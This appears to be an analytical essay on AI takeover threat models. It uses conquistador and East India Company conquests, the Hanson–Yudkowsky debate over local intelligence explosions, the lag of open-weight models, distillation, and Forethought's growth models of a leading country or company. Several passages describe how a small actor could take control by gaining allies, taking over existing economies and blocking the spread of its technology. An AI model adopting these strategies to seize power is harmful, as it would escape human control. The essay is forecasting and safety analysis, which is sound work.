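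Kokotajlo thought European technology was better but not overwhelming. He doubted that 500 local warriors with the same weapons and training could have conquered Mexico, and gave much of the credit to the Spaniards' experience of conquest and diplomacy. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk that June, he described conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which a small force wins a fight, gains allies and uses them in the next. When a listener suggested that steel armor had made the Spaniards nearly invulnerable, he replied that many had switched to Aztec cloth armor because it was more comfortable and almost as good.

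### Disease, allies and support from home

Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, objected that most historians attribute the American conquests mainly to Old World diseases. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had held the emperor captive, and that it also killed Cortés's allies. He added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption" to his post, then withdrew it after reading three histories.

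He was probably too quick to withdraw it. Cortés was defeated when he tried to rule Mexico before the smallpox epidemic, and succeeded when he tried again after it. The epidemic also killed the emperor who had led the resistance, within months of his taking power. In Peru, an epidemic and a civil war had weakened the empire before Pizarro arrived. Afonso had no such help, but as Barnett noted, he took trading ports rather than whole civilizations.

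Local allies mattered at least as much. In the final assault on Tenochtitlán, Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army. The peoples who joined him had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. After the conquest, the Spaniards kept much of the existing system of tribute and forced labor, with local elites running it. Cortés took over a working economy, so he did not need to produce an empire's worth of goods himself. An AI project could do something similar if it persuaded enough people, or a government, to act for it.

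Support from home is harder to weigh. Cortés was acting against orders, and he gained many of his later soldiers by defeating the force sent to arrest him. But his ships, steel and trained men came from a European economy, and his claim to speak for a distant king helped him get an audience with the emperor. By Maddison's estimates, Spain produced somewhat more than Mexico in 1500, so if Spain counts as the conqueror, the side with more output won. Portugal is a better example of a smaller economy winning, since it produced about a hundredth as much as India, though Afonso had more help from home than the other two.

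The British East India Company shows that a firm could also make such a conquest. In 1757 its commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, won the battle of Plassey with about 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, after arranging for a senior enemy general to hold back. The company gained about £2.5 million, more than it earned from a year's imports into England in the 1770s. Its rule over Bengal grew out of that victory.

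These are successes picked from a longer list of expeditions. Kokotajlo estimated that six to twelve others wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, later marched into Florida with about 300 men, and four survived.

The cases still show that a small group can gain control of a much larger society without first out-producing it. A project that took power this way might never be more capable than the rest of the world combined. In that case its rise would not be a local intelligence explosion in the sense Hanson and Yudkowsky debated, and a low ceiling on any organization's share of world output would not rule it out. But no one has ever conquered the whole world. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk observed that premodern empires rarely held more than about 60 million people. The Mongols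 reached about 110 million, roughly a quarter of everyone then alive, and their empire split in a war of succession within a generation.

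## Whether one AI project could out-innovate the rest of the world

A project that invented faster than everyone else combined would not need to conquer anyone or, at first, sell much. Premise 4, that nothing known about AI is strong enough to overturn the historical record, therefore depends largely on whether AI could give one project such a lead.

### Shares of the world's research

Even the largest companies account for only a few percent of the world's research spending. The world spends close to $3 trillion a year on research and development, at purchasing power parity. Alphabet spent $49 billion in 2024, or about 1.7% of that. Amazon reported $89 billion, or 3%, but that figure includes the cost of running its data centers. These shares would be somewhat larger at market exchange rates.

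The shares were smaller when corporate laboratories were at their height. Colin Norman of the Worldwatch Institute estimated world research spending at about $150 billion a year in 1979. General Motors spent nearly $2 billion that year, or 1.3%, and IBM about $1.4 billion, or 0.9%. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, cost around $1 billion a year, or less than 1%.

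Governments have held far larger shares of research than of output. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the United States did 69% of the world's research in 1960 and that American defense research alone made up more than a third of the world total. Soviet data are unreliable, so the true shares were probably lower. The government paid for the defense work, but contractors and universities did much of it. What they learned about integrated circuits and computer networks soon spread to firms and countries that had not paid for it.

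Spending is only a rough guide to innovation. Bell Labs invented the transistor, the basis of modern electronics, on a small fraction of the world's research budget. But the gains spread to other firms. AT&T, Bell Labs' parent company, began licensing the transistor in 1952 for $25,000 per firm, and within a few years the Japanese company that became Sony was selling transistor radios.

### Why Hanson expects advances to spread

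Hanson thinks that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances, with an occasional big one. If a few large advances carried most of the value, one team could jump far ahead by finding one. When there are many small advances, no team finds more than a fraction of them, and each gets the rest from other teams, which sell them, leak them or fail to prevent copying. A project that cuts itself off from other teams is left with only its own discoveries.

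In an exchange recounted in Sotala's *AI-Foom Debate Summary*, Hanson compared an AI project trying to out-innovate the rest of the world to a person working alone on a private programming language. A language with many users improves faster than one with few, so that person needs a huge advantage to keep up.

Hanson's UberTool thought experiment imagines a company whose mutually improving tools soon let it dominate most industries. Most people would doubt that story, and Hanson asked why they should find it more believable when it is about an AI. His real example was Engelbart, who in 1968 showed his team's tools, including video conferencing, to about 1,000 computer professionals, decades before most people had anything like them.

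Hanson wrote in *Friendly Teams* (2008) that Engelbart's tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. This is a single case, and Engelbart never suggested that his team might take over the world. A shortage of money and commercial skill could explain the outcome just as well as a shortage of small insights.

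### A test with citations

In 2018 Hanson proposed using citations to check whether AI research is unusually lumpy, meaning that a few big advances dominate it. If it is, citations in machine learning should be more concentrated on a few papers than those in other fields. He was responding to Yudkowsky, who had pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program unveiled in 2017 by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The program used no human knowledge of Go and still beat the earlier versions. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how earthquakes vary in size, although two in a row would be stronger evidence.

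Citations are concentrated to about the same degree in most disciplines. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distributions for different fields fall on nearly the same curve. Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano reported this in 2008 and fitted a lognormal curve with a variance of about 1.3. On that curve, the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 44%.

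Hanson treated the matter as fairly settled in AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that citations are equally lumpy in every field, and not very lumpy in any. He agreed that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, was a lump, but said it was no larger than others in 70 years of computer innovation. The citation finding covers research in general, so it is not the test he had proposed, which was to examine recent machine learning papers separately.

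There are also reasons to doubt that citations can answer the question. Hanson noted that a paper's citations might depend on its rank within its field, in which case every field would show the same curve however much its advances varied in size. He thought this unlikely. A commenter gave the example of the first atomic bomb, where many small improvements each added nothing to the largest explosion anyone could make, until together they took it from zero to about 20 kilotons. Research can therefore advance in small steps while the capability it produces arrives all at once. Leading AI companies also now keep many of their methods secret, so those methods collect no citations.

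### How much of its own progress a project makes

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved too small a part of the work. A mouse saves time at the keyboard, but most of the labor of writing or designing something happens in the brain, which Engelbart could not improve.

If one kind of work accounts for a share *f* of a project's progress, and the project gets better at that work by a proportion *b*, its overall progress speeds up by *f* × *b*. A 50% improvement in work that accounts for 1% of progress speeds up the project by only 0.5%. If the work accounts for half of the progress, the same improvement speeds up the project by 25%, which is much more likely to lead to further improvements.

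Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each fission triggers more than one other on average and dies out if it triggers fewer. Suppose each improvement would lead to *r* others of the same size if a project made all its own progress. If the project makes only a share *f* of its progress, each improvement leads to *rf* others, so the cascade grows only when *f* is greater than 1/*r*. This requires an *r* above 100 if the share is 1%, but only above 2 if the share is one half.

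A cascade of improvements that dies out does not get a project far. In Yudkowsky's example, a 50% gain leads to a further 10% and then 1%, which together make the project 67% more productive. That is not enough to out-innovate a world with a thousand times as many brains. He therefore agreed with Hanson that a company cannot pull far ahead while it depends on thousands or millions of engineers elsewhere. He expected this to change once the tool was itself a mind that could do those engineers' work.

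Hanson objected that a model built around the speed of researchers leaves out too much. The economy already has many loops in which one improvement helps produce another, and none of them has let one organization take over the world. Cheaper transport, for example, creates larger markets, which allow production on a larger scale.

An AI company that buys its chips makes little of its own progress in hardware, however good its AI researchers become. It can make much more of its own progress in software, especially if its models do the research. Its software research still starts from decades of published work, but once it has that work, it may not need much from outsiders.

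### Emulation as a threshold

Hanson conceded that one team could gain a sudden lead in brain emulation, because an emulation is worth little until it works fully and can do a person's job. He still doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead, because there are few ways to emulate a brain and the first success would attract enormous investment.

He expected the leader to start selling emulated workers once they cost much less than human wages, even if this risked more leaks. Buyers might need months or years to accept these workers. The winner could earn trillions, and its home country might come to dominate the world as much as Britain once did.

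The value of a year's lead depends on the speed of growth. At the world economy's present pace, a year's lead amounts to about 5% more output. If the leader doubled its output every month while its rivals stood still, it would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. Hanson's reassurance therefore depends on customers and regulators slowing the leader down, as well as on rivals being close behind.

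### How far ahead the leaders are

The leaders in AI have not publicly pulled far ahead of their rivals. In *Foom Update* (May 2022), Hanson observed that the best systems were not much better than the second and third best, and took this as weak evidence against one system ending up far ahead. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now allow a more precise comparison.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open one. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at release. The research group Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four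 months.

Other comparisons show a wider gap. Barry puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber abilities, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, reports a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with private ones. Private tests are harder to train for, so the public scores may overstate the open models' abilities.

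Much of the catching up involves distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by the Chinese firm Alibaba. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Prominent American companies borrow too, building products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026).

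All this supports Hanson's account of how advances spread, but many versions of a local intelligence explosion would take less time than the three-month lag. A project that needed only six weeks to outgrow the world would finish before a rival three months behind reached its starting point. The lag would protect the rest of the world only if the explosion took longer than three months, or if the leader needed outside help to keep going.

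The gap is probably wider still for the models that companies keep for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use.

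If companies withheld their stronger models from customers, rivals could no longer distill those models by buying access and collecting the answers. AI also does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so each produces a larger share of its own progress. A laboratory whose researchers were mostly AIs would have fewer people for competitors to hire or for spies to recruit. These changes weaken two parts of Hanson's mechanism, the leaks and the need for outside help. But at least two companies have these stronger models, so secrecy alone would not rid either of close rivals.

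### What each man expected

Yudkowsky later claimed that he "came off better than Robin Hanson", judging by what had happened since their debate. He was responding to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expected rapid but fairly smooth progress. Christiano complained that both sides could call almost anything unsurprising afterwards, and pressed Yudkowsky for forecasts.

Yudkowsky has a good case on the pace of AI. In 2019 Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away, which now looks far too slow. In 2008 he had thought it reasonable that people would have to enter knowledge by hand until an AI knew enough to learn for itself. He had in mind Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of facts and rules. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work, and today's models instead learn mostly from vast amounts of raw text.

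At Christiano's prompting, Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, by the end of 2025. Christiano first said under 4%, then 8%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, which by Bayes' rule favors Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least two to one. Two companies reaching gold within days of each other fits Hanson's view better than the idea of a lone leader.

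Hanson predicted how AI projects would relate to one another more accurately than Yudkowsky did. Hanson expected commercial systems to settle on common standards, as cars had, and most leading language models now use variants of one design, the transformer. Yudkowsky expected AIs to find it very hard to trade what they had learned. He thought two AIs that each saw an apple for the first time would store the idea in effectively different languages, so each would do better to learn for itself. Distillation, which trains one model on another's output, avoids this problem because the output is ordinary text.

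Yudkowsky also expected a self-improving AI to "either flatline or blow up". As Sotala summarizes it, his analysis seemed to rule out programmers smoothly pushing an AI from human level to somewhat beyond it without an explosion. In mathematics, companies have pushed models past most human experts over a few years, and no explosion has followed. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that people still direct much of the work, so AI is not yet improving itself in the way he described. The evidence so far comes from people improving AI with AI's help, and premise 4 is better supported in that case than it will be if AI takes over all the work.

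### When the leader starts large

A leader that is already large needs less of an advantage. In Forethought's model, output pays for more AI labor, which produces more output, so a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. Output at time *t* is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is the starting output and *k* is a constant. Output approaches infinity as *t* approaches 1/(kY₀), which is sooner for a larger economy. If one country starts with an output of 25 and another with 20, the smaller country's output has reached only 100 when the larger one's becomes infinite. Real economies would reach physical limits first, but the leader could be far ahead by then.

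If the other countries trade freely with one another, they grow like one large economy, so the leader needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought says that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. Maddison's figures for 1700 to 1870 show only a threefold rise. Tripling the ratio of American output to everyone else's would bring the United States to about half.

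The leader would also have to stop others from copying its technology, which would be hard because the gains from trade are so large. American AIs would be most useful when directing workers and factories around the world, and new machines built in Germany would stay there. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to block the spread of technology.

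Powerful AI could also make individual firms larger, according to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, a chapter by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of transformative AI. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners cannot gather the local knowledge that individuals hold. If AI can record that knowledge and a head office can process it, central control works better and firms can profitably grow. This strengthens Ngo's case against Hanson's account of why firms stay small, though a larger firm could still be a tiny part of the world economy.

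Forethought considers how one company might go further. The company would first need to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's computing power. That would give it nearly all of the world's cognitive labor, adjusted for quality, but very little of the world's output, because production also needs factories, machines and other physical capital, of which the rest of the world has about $400 trillion.

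Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, about a four-hundredth of the world's total, and has nine months before a rival catches up. Its capital would have to double every month to reach $512 trillion. Forethought estimates a doubling time of about a year for the period just after human-level AI. At that rate, the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. The author later judged much faster doubling more plausible, because the company would by then have AI well beyond human level, but still considered the scenario unlikely. It also requires governments not to intervene.
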